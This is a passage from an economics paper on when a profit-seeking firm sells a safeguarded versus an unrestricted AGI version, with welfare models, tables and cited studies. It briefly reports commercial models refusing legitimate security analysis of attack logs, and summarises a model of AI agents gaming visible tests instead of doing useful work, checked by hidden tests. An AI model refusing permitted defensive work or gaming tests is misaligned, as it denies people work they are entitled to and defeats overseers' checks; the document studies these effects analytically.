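When the firm sells both versions, each ordinary user adds *v* − *c* to welfare and each capability-seeking user adds *v* + *d* − *h*. When it sells everyone the unrestricted version, an ordinary user adds *v* − *h* instead, and nothing changes for the others. Averaged over all users, welfare is higher with both versions by

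$$(1-\lambda)(h-c).$$

Giving ordinary users the safe version rather than the unrestricted one is therefore worthwhile if *c* is below *h*. It must also be below *v*, because a product that costs more to supply than it is worth to its user is a waste even if it is harmless. The social threshold is

$$c_{\text{social}} = \min(v,\ h).$$

Suppose *h* is $30. The social threshold is then $30 and the private threshold is still $10. Safety is worth its cost to society but not to the firm whenever

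$$\frac{\lambda d}{1-\lambda} < c < h.$$

| Unit cost of safety, *c* | Welfare per user with both versions | Welfare per user with the unrestricted version alone | What the firm sells | Welfare lost by the firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $102 | $78 | both | none |
| $5 | $98 | $78 | both | none |
| $15 | $90 | $78 | unrestricted only | $12 |
| $20 | $86 | $78 | unrestricted only | $8 |
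| $30 | $78 | $78 | unrestricted only | none |
| $40 | $70 | $78 | unrestricted only | none |

At a unit cost of $20, dropping the safe version raises the firm's profit from $92 to $100 per user. Capability-seeking users save $40 each, or $8 averaged over all users. Together, the firm and its customers gain $16 per user, the amount they no longer spend on safety. Third parties lose $24 per user because average harm rises from $6 to $30. With 10 million users, the net loss to society is $80 million.

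The loss to society is largest just above the private threshold, where safety is cheapest. At a unit cost of $10.10, the firm gains 8 cents per user by dropping the safe version and society loses $15.92. A very small subsidy or charge could reverse that decision. Near a unit cost of $30, it would take a much larger one to prevent a very small loss.

A larger *h* widens the gap because it raises the social threshold but not the private one. A real company can ignore more of *h* when the damage is harder to trace back to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the market failures in AI, since companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims bear costs that the product's price does not include. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar gap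 among companies that adopt AI. When part of the loss from a security breach falls on outsiders, these companies deploy more AI than is best for society.

The gap disappears in a market where the firm would rather lose its ordinary users than cut the price of the unrestricted version. Take the earlier example in which half of all users would pay a premium of $150, and suppose *c* is $50 and *h* is $80. If the firm drops the safe version, it charges $250 for the unrestricted one. The other half of its users still buy it, while ordinary users go without AGI rather than switch to the harmful version. Harm averages $40 per user either way, so *h* doesn't affect the choice. The firm would lose its $50 margin on each ordinary user, and society would lose the same $50, because the firm was collecting everything the safe version was worth to them. For both the firm and society, the value of *c* above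 which the safe version is worth dropping is therefore *v*.

### Safety that costs more than the harm it prevents

The firm can also sell a safe version when society would be better off without it. Suppose *h* is only $3 and *c* is $5. Because *c* is below the $10 threshold, the firm sells both versions and earns $104 per user instead of $100. But society spends $5 on each ordinary user to prevent $3 of damage, so welfare is $103.40 per user, compared with $105 if the firm sold only the unrestricted version.

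The firm's extra $4 comes from its capability-seeking customers, who pay $8 more per user on average. Half of that goes on safety, and the firm keeps the rest. The firm counts this transfer as a gain and will spend real resources to get it. If *h* were zero, the safe version would be like IBM's slow printer, with safeguards in place of the five extra chips.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a related excess in decisions about releasing models. A laboratory that already has a powerful model can keep it on its own servers, give selected defenders an early copy, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with or without safeguards. Controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence on the laboratory, whether or not it delays attackers, so the laboratory may restrict access more than is best for society. It may also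 publish too freely if doing so helps to establish its model as a standard while the harm from misuse falls on others.

Excessive restriction harms society differently in the two models. The AGI firm wastes the money it spends on safeguards, while Commey's laboratory deprives people of a tool they could have used for protection. The two-group model leaves out this second loss because it assumes that ordinary users lose nothing from the limits. Commey's example is an incident that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. An autonomous agent had broken into parts of the company's systems, and staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. The models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen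 or how much they delay defenders.

In Commey's simulations, controlled access was the best policy for society in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. That share ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how often real laboratories restrict too much. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the most restrictive policy is best.

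Competition can also produce too much safety. In Tsoy's model, a business that makes its AI system safer lowers its own costs and wins sales from its rivals. When competition is strong enough, businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the combined gains of companies and consumers. Three competitors are enough to cause this overspending when their products are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1). But Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and some of the apparent excess could be worthwhile once that harm is included.

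### When society would want only the safe version

So far capability-seeking users have kept the unrestricted version. Moving one of them to the safe version would cost society the premium, *d*, that they place on the missing capabilities, plus the unit cost, *c*. It would prevent harm of *h*. Society would therefore want the firm to sell only the safe version if

$$h > d + c.$$

With *d* at $40 and *c* at $20, this happens when *h* is above $60. If *h* is $80, welfare is $80 per user with the safe version alone, $76 with both versions and $28 with the unrestricted version alone. The firm's profits run in the opposite order, at $80 per user from the safe version alone, $92 from both and $100 from the unrestricted version alone.

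For *h* between $20 and $60, the best outcome for society is for the firm to sell both versions, as price discrimination can lead it to do. This depends on counting the full premium as a benefit, whatever the customer wants the extra capabilities for. That seems right for a chemist who is tired of refusals, but much less so for someone who wants to make a poison. If the premium were not counted, it would be best for everyone to have the safe version as soon as *h* exceeded *c*. With *h* at $30 and *c* at $20, welfare would be $80 with the safe version alone, compared with $78 with both. The social threshold for ordinary users would not change, since they pay no premium.

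### When one unrestricted user is enough

The calculation so far assumes that each unrestricted user adds the same amount of harm, as with pollution. This suits fraud or harassment, but not a capability that could cause a catastrophe as soon as a single person had it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares the danger from bad actors to that from nuclear weapons, which have been manageable because they are so rare.

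Suppose one harm, *H*, follows once anybody has the unrestricted version, and does not grow if more people get it. To compare it with the other amounts, express *H* as the total damage divided by the number of users. A safe version sold beside the unrestricted one then prevents nothing, and costs (1 − λ)*c* per user. The real choice is between selling only the safe version, which yields *v* − *c*, and selling everyone the unrestricted one, which yields *v* + λ*d* − *H*. The safe version alone is better if

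$$H > c + \lambda d.$$

When *c* is $20, the right-hand side is $28. The table compares a harm of $30 from each unrestricted user with a single harm that also comes to $30 per user.

| What the firm sells | Welfare if each unrestricted user does $30 of harm | Welfare if one unrestricted user is enough to cause all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | $86 | $62 |
| Safe version only | $80 | $80 |
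| Unrestricted version only | $78 | $78 |

Selling both versions is the best outcome in one column and the worst in the other, although the harm from selling everyone the unrestricted version is the same in both. Price discrimination therefore cannot reduce this kind of danger. Even when safety costs nothing extra and the firm chooses to sell both versions, a fifth of its customers have the unrestricted one, when even one customer having it is too many.

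Many risks lie between these extremes. Suppose there are 10 million users, and each user of the unrestricted version has a small, independent chance of causing the catastrophe. Selling both versions cuts the number of people using the unrestricted one from 10 million to 2 million.

| Chance that one unrestricted user causes the catastrophe | Overall chance if everyone has the unrestricted version | Overall chance if the firm sells both versions |
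|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1 million | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the top row, harm falls almost in proportion to the drop in unrestricted users, so the per-use model works well. In the bottom row, the safe version barely reduces harm. A product could move from the top row to the bottom as it became more capable, and the change would not appear in the firm's figures.

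### A version that is only partly safe

Real safeguards prevent only a share *s* of the harm per use, so an ordinary user with the safe version still causes harm of (1 − *s*)*h*. The safe version is then worth its cost to society only if *c* is below *sh*. If *h* is $30 and the safeguards prevent half the harm, the social threshold falls from $30 to $15. A firm that dropped this version at a unit cost of $20 would be making the right decision for society, even though its only motive was profit.

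The private threshold does not depend on *s*. Suppose the firm can choose between a $2 safeguard that prevents a tenth of the harm and an $8 safeguard that prevents all of it, and customers value the two products equally. The firm would choose the $2 safeguard, because it would earn $106.40 per user with that one and $101.60 with the $8 safeguard. Compared with selling only the unrestricted version, the $2 safeguard raises welfare by 80 cents per user and the $8 safeguard raises it by $17.60.

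The firm has a reason not to make the safeguard too weak, because capability-seeking users who could do everything they wanted under it would have no reason to pay the premium. But the limits the firm needs are ones that inconvenience those users, and these may not be the ones that prevent the most harm. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) discusses a similar problem, in which AI companies give some customers better access than others and cite safety as the reason. It judges such a restriction by the share of outside damage it prevents. If the damage is large and the restriction prevents much of it, society can gain even though the company's motive is to hold back competitors, but if the share is close to zero, the safety argument is a pretext.

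When a single user can cause a catastrophe, an imperfect safeguard may not help much, even if the firm sells only the safe version. Suppose there are again 10 million users, and one in a million would cause a catastrophe with the unrestricted version. A safe version that stops 90% of these attempts still leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe, and one that stops 99% leaves about a 10% chance.

A safeguard can be useful even if skilled people can remove it. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers strip the safeguards from open weights, but casual ones often don't. The safeguards are worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause defenders and the benefits they take away from other users, after allowing for any difference in lasting damage. In the illustrative baseline, they deter 62% of casual misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective, and society is better off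 with them.

### How large the harm could be

The harm in the model should include only damage that would not have happened anyway. If attackers can get an equivalent system elsewhere, selling them this one adds less harm. Commey assumes, for illustration, that a sophisticated attacker without access would find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average. Under that assumption, there is a 39% chance that, one year after a release, such an attacker has the capability only because of the release. Casual attackers have far fewer alternatives, so they would otherwise lack nearly all of the capability the release gives them. Substitutes may arrive quickly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier on its cybersecurity tests.

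The other extreme is the possibility that AI kills everyone. Jones values avoiding this risk at about $10 million per life, the figure US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

Society should not necessarily spend $100,000 per person, because the spending may not work. Jones therefore models a population that faces a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade and can pay to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best level of spending falls to 5.9% of GDP a year.

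Jones has no data to estimate these numbers, and the best amount to spend depends heavily on them. Across 10 million random combinations of assumptions, the optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These results don't depend on giving weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

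Even a tiny risk of this kind would settle society's choice in the two-group model. If everyone at risk is also a user and a life is valued at $10 million, a harm of $28 per user corresponds to a 2.8 in a million chance of death. Jones's baseline risk is more than 3,500 times as large. So if selling unrestricted AGI to anybody raised the risk of extinction by three in a million, and selling the safe version did not, society would want only the safe version. The firm would still drop the safe version at a unit cost of $10.

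The value of AGI to its users, *v*, does not affect this comparison, because people get it from the safe version too. The choice is much harder without a safe version. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), society can only use a risky AI or stop using it. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% risk of extinction each year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a 2% annual risk, it is best to stop at once. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, it is best to stop after four and a half years even at the 1% risk.

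This dilemma returns when the safe version is only partly safe. If the unrestricted version carried a 1% risk of extinction and the safe version removed only half of it, the remaining 0.5% risk would still impose a cost equivalent to $50,000 per person. Replacing the unrestricted version with the safe one would be an enormous improvement, but society should want the firm to sell even the safe version only if AGI were worth over $50,000 more to each user than it cost to supply safely.

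### A gap that does not come from customers

Private and social interests can diverge even when no customer wants anything dangerous. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Pinter (2026) studies companies that give computing capacity to AI agents. An agent may divert some of this capacity from useful work to something its owner never wanted, such as scoring well on a test without doing the job. A loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

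Market prices partly restrain the agents. When they divert more, companies need fewer workers to go with the useful AI that remains, so wages fall. This makes useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents also care about profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint because it reduces the profit an agent can expect from useful work without affecting the reward for a good test score.

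Each owner knows that a common loss is possible but ignores how its own investment affects the probability. It also ignores that when every company installs more AI, wages rise and agents divert more. In Pinter's one-industry model, companies therefore install too much AI capacity, provided the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. In a numerical example, the last unit of capacity brings society a benefit of 0.141 at a cost of 0.200, and the best amount of capacity is 14% below what the market installs.

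With two industries, the result can be reversed. If makers of consumer devices install more AI, software becomes scarce relative to devices and its price rises. Agents in software companies then have more reason to do useful work. In one example, diversion falls more in software than it rises in devices, so society would gain from more AI capacity in the device industry. This gain disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

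Pinter has little evidence on how large these effects are. Instead of data, the paper uses 12 sets of estimates from four AI models. The central values of these estimates imply a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year. Two of the models' more adverse scenarios imply chances of about 68% and 83%.

Owners in this model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that catch an agent gaming the visible ones. They do not necessarily buy too little of it. When every company verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. Without the common risk, society would gain if all companies verified slightly less. With the risk, companies could be verifying too much or too little, though moving a little spending from new capacity to verification would help. An owner in Pinter's model has a reason to pay for control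 because a diverted agent wastes the owner's computing capacity, whereas the AGI firm wastes none of its own resources when it sells an unrestricted version that works exactly as the customer wishes.

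## How the answer depends on what users value

The $10 threshold comes from a market in which four out of five users lose nothing from the safety limits and the fifth would pay $40 to avoid them. The threshold changes with the pattern of demand. Under one simple pattern it is zero, so the firm would not sell the safe version even if it cost nothing extra to supply.

### When the limits cost everyone the same share

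Suppose users differ in how much they value AGI, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 (where 1 could stand for $100), and the safe version's limits make it 20% less useful to each of them. Someone who would pay 0.5 for the unrestricted version would then pay 0.4 for the safe one. Assume for now that neither version has a unit cost. If the firm sells only the unrestricted version, its best price is 0.5. Half of all users buy at that price, so the firm earns an average of 0.25 per user, counting those who don't buy.

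To see what a safe version could add, we can treat the price of the unrestricted version as the price of the safe one plus an upgrade fee for removing the limits. Every buyer then effectively pays the price of the safe version. The best price for the safe version is 0.4, at which users with values above 0.5 buy it. The best upgrade fee is 0.1, which the same users pay. Nobody buys only the safe version, and the two charges add up to the 0.5 that the firm was already charging.

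If the firm sold some safe copies anyway, it could price them at 0.36. That would attract users with values between 0.45 and 0.5, who are 5% of the total, and would bring in 0.018 averaged over all users. But the firm would have to cut the price of the unrestricted version from 0.50 to 0.46 to stop its existing customers from switching, which would cost it 0.02. The firm loses money with any constant fraction, which is why McAfee finds such versions unprofitable. A positive *c* adds to the loss, so the private threshold in this market is zero.

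McAfee's theorem also covers a reduced version that lowers the product's value by the same *amount* for every buyer, such as one with limits that waste an hour of everyone's time when everyone values an hour equally. All buyers would then pay the same fee to remove the limits, so the firm could not use the limits to tell them apart. If an hour is worth more to some buyers than to others, the limits may separate them. McAfee analyses grocery coupons this way, as a discount that takes time to find. Coupons are profitable when the net value of the product, as a proportion of the buyer's wage, falls as wages rise, which is roughly what economists mean by a necessity.

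### What has to rise with willingness to pay

*When is price discrimination profitable* gives a more general condition. Offering both versions is profitable when upgrading a customer from the reduced version to the full one raises the surplus from the sale by a larger percentage for customers with a higher willingness to pay. This surplus excludes harm to third parties.

In the market just described, the upgrade adds 25% to the product's value for every user, so the condition fails. In the two-group model with free safety, the condition holds because the upgrade adds nothing for ordinary users and 40% for capability-seeking users, who would also pay more. For AI generally, the condition requires that the people who would pay most for the product also lose the largest share of its value to the limits. It holds, for example, if a security firm pays a lot and often runs into refusals, while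 a household pays little and asks for recipes.

The opposite could also be true. Suppose companies that use AI for bookkeeping would pay $140 for either version, while hobbyists and petty fraudsters would pay $100 for the unrestricted version and $60 for the safe one. If the firm sells the unrestricted version at $100 to reach the second group, the companies can buy it at that price too, so they will not pay more than $100 for the safe one. Adding the safe version then earns the firm nothing, even when *c* is zero. Total demand for dangerous capabilities could be as large as in the original model, but here it comes from the customers who would pay less for AI.

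In the two-group model, the firm drops the safe version even though the percentage condition holds. With *c* at $20, an upgrade raises the surplus from an ordinary user by 25% (from $80 to $100) and from a capability-seeking user by 75% (from $80 to $140), so the percentage still rises with willingness to pay. McAfee's proof, however, starts from a seller whose single price excludes some buyers, and shows that the seller can add to profit by selling the reduced version to the excluded buyers who would pay the most. At $100 the AGI firm excludes nobody, so it has no such buyers to gain.

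### A market where cost moves users gradually

Suppose users' values for the unrestricted version are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the safe version is worth the same to each user only up to a ceiling of 0.5. Users who value the unrestricted version at 0.5 or less lose nothing from the limits. Someone who values it at 0.9 gets only 0.5 from the safe version, because the other 0.4 comes from what the limits remove.

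The firm sells the safe version at 0.5. A lower price would attract more users, but the price of the unrestricted version would have to fall with it, and that would cost at least as much as the newcomers brought in. If the unrestricted version costs *p*, users with values above *p* buy it, and those between 0.5 and *p* buy the safe one. Profit per user is

$$p(1-p) + (p-0.5)(0.5-c),$$

which is highest at *p* = 0.75 − *c*/2. The share of users with the safe version is therefore (0.5 − *c*)/2, and the share with the unrestricted version is (0.5 + *c*)/2. The other half buy nothing.

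We can compare this with what is best for society by taking the half of users who buy as given and setting *h* at 0.4. Moving a buyer with value θ from the unrestricted version to the safe one reduces the value they get by θ − 0.5, adds a cost of *c*, and prevents 0.4 of harm. So the safe version is better for society when the buyer's value is below 0.9 − *c*.

| Unit cost of safety, *c* | Price of the unrestricted version | Users who buy the unrestricted version | Users who buy the safe version | Buyers society would want to have the safe version, as a share of all users |
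|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 45% | 5% | none |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | none | none |

Each rise of 0.1 in the cost moves 5% of users to the unrestricted version. In the two-group model, a rise of 20 cents could move 80% of them. When *c* is below 0.3, the firm supplies too little safety, mainly because it ignores the harm. When *c* is above 0.3, it supplies too much, because it keeps the unrestricted version expensive to earn more from its keenest customers. This leaves some other users with safeguards that cost more than they are worth.

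The error is most expensive when safety is free. Society would then want another 15% of users to have the safe version, whereas in the two-group example with *h* at $30, the firm's choice was the best one at that cost. The cut-off of 0.3 comes from the formula 2*h* − 0.5. If *h* is above 0.5, the firm supplies too little safety at any cost at which it sells the safe version at all, and if *h* is below 0.25, it always supplies too much. (These comparisons leave out the people who buy nothing. When *c* is below 0.4, some of them would be worth supplying with the safe version, which is the usual complaint about monopoly.)

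The change can still be abrupt when users' tastes vary. If the ceiling rises to 0.8, the limits affect only the keenest fifth of users. When safety is free, 40% of users buy the safe version at 0.5 and 10% buy the unrestricted one at 0.6. The firm earns 0.26 per user, barely more than the 0.25 it would earn from the unrestricted version alone. Once *c* passes about 0.026, the firm drops the safe version, and the share of users with the unrestricted one jumps from 11% to 50%.

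The two cases differ in the middle of the market. With a ceiling of 0.5, nearly every buyer loses something from the limits, so the firm can narrow the price gap and get customers to switch versions a few at a time. With a ceiling of 0.8, most buyers lose nothing and would all switch at once if the gap closed. Safeguards that most people never notice are good for users, but they also make the firm more likely to withdraw the safe version suddenly.

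### When ordinary users want the safe version

So far nobody has wanted safety for its own sake. Return to the two-group model and suppose each ordinary user would pay *w* more for the safe version than for the unrestricted one. The firm can raise the price of the safe version to *v* + *w*, and the private threshold becomes

$$c_{\text{private}} = w + \min\left(v,\ \frac{\lambda d}{1-\lambda}\right).$$

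Society gains the same *w* whenever an ordinary user has the safe version, so its threshold rises by the same amount:

$$c_{\text{social}} = w + \min(v,\ h).$$

With *w* at $15 and *h* at $30, the private threshold is $25 and the social threshold is $45. A firm with a unit cost of $20 now keeps the safe version, which it would have dropped before. The gap between the thresholds is still $20 wide, but it now covers higher costs. A firm whose *c* is $35 still drops the safe version, which was the right choice before but is now the wrong one.

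If users value safety, the firm also no longer needs capability-seeking customers to pay for everyone else's safety. If *w* and *c* are both $8, ordinary users cover the cost themselves, and the firm is willing to sell them the safe version even if nobody wants the unrestricted one.

*w* can be negative. A safe version that refuses harmless requests, or makes people wait while a filter checks the answer, is worth less to ordinary users than the unrestricted one. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat assistant users, content filtering was the second most common frustration, after invented answers. If refusals and delays take $6 off the value of the safe version for both groups, the private threshold falls from $10 to $4 and the social threshold from $30 to $24. If they take off more than $10, the firm will not sell the safe version even when it is free to supply, while society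 would still want it sold. Reducing the value lost to wrongful refusals by $1 per user therefore helps the safe version as much as cutting its running cost by $1.

The average value of *w* can be misleading, because it also matters how *w* varies across users. Suppose half the ordinary users would pay $20 extra for the safe version, the other half would pay nothing extra, and *c* is $5.

| What the firm sells | Profit per user | Users with the unrestricted version |
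|---|---|---|
| Safe version at $100, unrestricted version at $140 | $104 | 20% |
| Safe version at $120, unrestricted version at $100 | $106 | 60% |
| Unrestricted version alone at $100 | $100 | 100% |

The firm profits most by charging more for the safe version, as a supermarket does for organic food. The half of ordinary users who care about safety buy it at $120. Everyone else buys the unrestricted version at $100, including the other ordinary users, who would have had the safe version if nobody had cared about safety. Unrestricted use is therefore 60%, three times what it would be without any demand for safety. If all ordinary users had instead been willing to pay $10 extra, which is the same on average, the firm would have sold them the safe version at $110 and unrestricted use would have stayed at 20%.

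### Harm to the user

The simplest reason to pay for safety is that an accident would hurt the buyer. Oi (1973), in *The Economics of Product Safety*, argued that buyers of a risky product choose the grade with the lowest full price, which is the shop price plus the damage they can expect to suffer. If an unrestricted AI agent costs $100 and can be expected to destroy $15 worth of its owner's files, its full price is $115, and the owner would pay up to $115 for a safe version that did the same work without accidents. In the model's terms, *w* is $15.

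Oi was writing about a proposal to make sellers liable for such accidents. Supporters expected liability to discourage the more hazardous grades, but Oi replied that economic theory did not support this and that, under fairly plausible conditions, firms could produce more of those grades.

The two-group model can produce such a case. Suppose ordinary users face the $15 loss, capability-seeking users do not, and *c* is $23. If users bear their own losses, the firm earns $101.60 from selling both versions and $100 from selling the unrestricted one alone, so it sells both. If the firm has to compensate users, ordinary users no longer fear the loss, and the firm can charge everyone $115 for the unrestricted version. It pays $15 back to each ordinary user but keeps the extra $15 from each capability-seeking user. Selling the unrestricted version alone now earns $103, so the firm drops the safe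 version.

This reasoning assumes that buyers know the risks. In *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information*, Goldberg (1974) objected that product safety is a problem only when buyers are poorly informed, so policy conclusions from a model of informed buyers are suspect. Goldberg proposed treating bans and liability rules as part of how consumers deal with information. Oi's rejoinder (1974), also titled *The Economics of Product Safety*, argued that policy should minimise the combined cost of accidents and accident prevention.

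Both points carry over to AI. The social threshold depends on the damage users actually suffer, as Oi's goal implies, but the private threshold depends on the damage they expect. If ordinary users put their expected loss at $3 when it is really $15, the firm can charge only $3 extra for safety. The private threshold is then $13 while the social threshold is still $45, so the gap widens from $20 to $32. Mistakes of this size seem quite possible for a new kind of product whose accidents few people have seen. Users who had read too many alarming stories could also make the opposite mistake and overpay for safety.

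### Legal exposure

A business may want the safe version because it would be liable for harm to others. Suppose the law makes every user pay $12 of the $30 of damage that unrestricted use causes. An ordinary user would then pay only $88 for the unrestricted version and still $100 for the safe one, so *w* is $12 and the private threshold rises to $22. The social threshold stays at $30 because unrestricted use still causes the same damage, whoever pays for it.

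Legal exposure therefore narrows the gap, in this case from $20 to $8, whereas a user's fear for their own files moves both thresholds together. Legal exposure has this effect only if users expect to be caught and are able to pay. Hospitals and banks probably meet both conditions, but a fraudster with a stolen credit card meets neither and was unlikely to buy the safe version anyway.

### Conscience

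Some people would pay extra to avoid contributing to harm. In *Retailing public goods*, Besley and Ghatak (2007) study a competitive market in which some consumers care about a public good and others are indifferent to it. A public good, such as cleaner air, benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Each firm chooses a price and how much of the public good to provide with each sale. In equilibrium, ethical brands that provide the public good coexist with neutral brands that don't. Consumers who care pay more for the ethical brand, and competition makes the price difference equal to its extra cost. Ethical products can therefore survive competition without any firm giving up profit.

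But the amount of good they do is too small. Besley and Ghatak show that it is the same as if caring consumers had donated money, because each counts only their own benefit from the purchase and not the benefit to everyone else who cares. Suppose a million users would each pay a hundredth of a cent to have one more person use safe AI. Together they value that switch at $100, five times its cost if *c* is $20. Yet no user would pay $20 to switch, since each values the result at only a hundredth of a cent. A sizeable *w* has to come from something more personal, such as the pleasure of doing right. Adding that motive to the model leaves its results essentially unchanged, and people may overstate how strongly they feel it. In British figures from 2005 that Besley and Ghatak cite, 83% of consumers intended to act ethically regularly, but about 5% consistently bought that way.

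Including users' conscience in the social threshold may also count the same harm twice. If an ordinary user pays $15 extra because they worry about the third parties, the social threshold of $45 includes both the third parties' $30 and the user's $15 of relief. Someone who considers this double counting would leave out the $15. The social threshold would then be $30 and the private threshold $25, which reduces the gap from $20 to $5.

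Even a user who is willing to pay needs to trust the firm. A customer can taste coffee but cannot taste whether the grower received a fair price, and a user of safe AI can't see whether the firm is running all the safeguards it charges for. Besley and Ghatak extend their model to firms that can take the higher price and skip the cost. A cheating firm gets caught with probability *q* in each period and then loses its caring customers for good. If a dollar next period is worth δ today, honesty pays only if

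$$\text{extra price} \ \ge\ \frac{1-\delta+q\delta}{q\delta} \times \text{extra cost}.$$

With δ at 0.9 and a one-in-five chance of detection, customers would have to pay about $31 extra to make the promise of a $20 safeguard credible. With a one-in-twenty chance, they would have to pay about $64 extra. A *w* of $25 would cover the cost of the safeguard but would not make the promise credible in either case. Firms with some protection from competition therefore have a reason to invite inspectors in, because a higher *q* lets them make a credible promise at a lower price.

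Regulation can also reduce demand that comes from conscience. In the same model, a weak standard that applies to every seller leaves the total amount of good unchanged, because ethical firms reduce their contribution by as much as neutral firms increase theirs. The total rises only if the standard is strong enough.

### Selling usage instead of safety

A firm can sell all its customers the same product and separate them by how much they may use it, rather than by what it does for them. Zhong (2025), in *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, models a monopolist whose customers differ in how urgently they need an answer. The firm could give each customer a different AI, but it earns the most by offering everyone the AI that a customer with unlimited access would choose and selling plans with different usage caps.

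Zhong compares an analyst who can wait overnight with a reporter on a deadline. The analyst buys a large allowance at a low price per unit, while the reporter buys a small one at a higher price per unit because an answer after the deadline is worthless. In the paper's numerical example, customers' urgency *r* is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the best cap is 1/(*r* − 1) units of time. A customer with an urgency of 1.1 gets 10 units, and the most urgent customer gets one. Selling these capped allowances earns about eight times as much as selling answers with a guaranteed delivery time.

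The same AI suits every customer because the search method that finds answers at the highest rate is best for anyone whose loss from waiting tapers off over time. The firm must also consider what each plan would tempt other customers to do, which gives it a reason to cut the service off at some point but no reason to make it worse before then. Real plans often look like this. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic sell developers priority and batch access to identical models, with batch access at roughly half the standard price.

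Zhong describes the common product as "preference-aligned" and concludes that the profit motive supports this side of alignment. But the preferences are the customer's, and Zhong makes no claim about harmlessness. A capability-seeking user prefers the unrestricted product. Combined with the two-group model, Zhong's result gives the firm less reason to sell the safe version, because it can use usage caps instead to charge some customers more.

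Let *e* be the extra amount that the firm could collect from each capability-seeking user by capping everyone else's use. As long as the firm would otherwise serve everyone, the private threshold becomes

$$w + \frac{\lambda(d-e)}{1-\lambda}.$$

If *e* is $20, as with the slow and fast versions considered earlier, the threshold is $5 plus *w*. If capability-seeking users are also the heaviest users, the firm might use caps to collect the whole $40, and the threshold would be just *w*. The premium would then give the firm no reason to sell a safe version, and its decision would depend on whether ordinary users would pay for safety.

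In practice, firms probably don't rely on caps alone to separate customers. Providers also sell larger and smaller models, which Zhong calls the clearest gap between the economic model and the data and attributes to differences other than urgency. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) assumes a platform that can vary the model's capability, its depth of reasoning, the length of text it can handle and usage limits for different groups of customers. Caps also do little to separate a person who wants one dangerous answer and hardly uses the product otherwise. The smallest plan is enough for that customer, so *e* is close to zero. The firm can charge such a person extra only by limiting what the cheap plan will answer, which brings the threshold back to $10 plus *w*.

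## Competition and a rival that sells only the safe version

The analysis so far assumes a single firm. In the two-group model, the $40 premium from capability-seeking users pays for everyone else's safety. The firm can collect that premium only while no competitor offers those users a better deal.

### Two identical firms

Suppose two profit-seeking firms have the same AGI and the same costs, and users care only about the version and the price. If one firm charges $100 for the unrestricted version, the other can take all its customers by charging $99, and the first can reply with $98. Prices stop falling when they reach the unit cost, which is zero for the unrestricted version and *c* for the safe one.

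At those prices an ordinary user saves *c* by choosing the unrestricted version. The safe version therefore survives only if ordinary users would pay more than that to have it:

$$w > c.$$

Capability-seeking users would still pay $40 extra, but neither firm can charge them that premium, so the private threshold falls from $10 plus *w* to *w*. If ordinary users don't care about safety, even a one-cent unit cost removes the safe version from the market. If some of them care and others don't, those who would pay more than *c* keep buying it, which is how Besley and Ghatak's ethical brands survive competition.

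Suppose *w* is zero, *c* is $5 and *h* is $30. A single firm would sell both versions and earn $104 per user. With two firms, users gain $108 each on average because they get AGI for free, and the firms earn nothing. Third parties lose another $24 per user because every user now has the unrestricted version. Every customer is better off, but welfare falls from $98 to $78 per user.

At a unit cost of $20, competition does no such damage, because the single firm would already have dropped the safe version. Competition can even help. When *h* was $3 and *c* was $5, it would end the single firm's wasteful spending on safeguards to collect the premium.

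Real competition is seldom this fierce, because customers get used to one product and rival products are never quite the same. If each firm could still collect half the premium, the threshold would be $5. A price war also prevents firms from recovering the cost of development, so a company that expected one might never enter the market.

### A free model that does what the limits forbid

A firm can lose the premium on its unrestricted version to a free open-weight model with no limits on its use, and still keep the rest of its market. Suppose the free model is too weak for most of the work people want from AGI, so nobody cancels a subscription, but is good enough at the tasks the safe version refuses. A capability-seeking user can then buy the safe version for $100 and use the free model for the refused requests, and has no reason to pay $140 for the unrestricted version.

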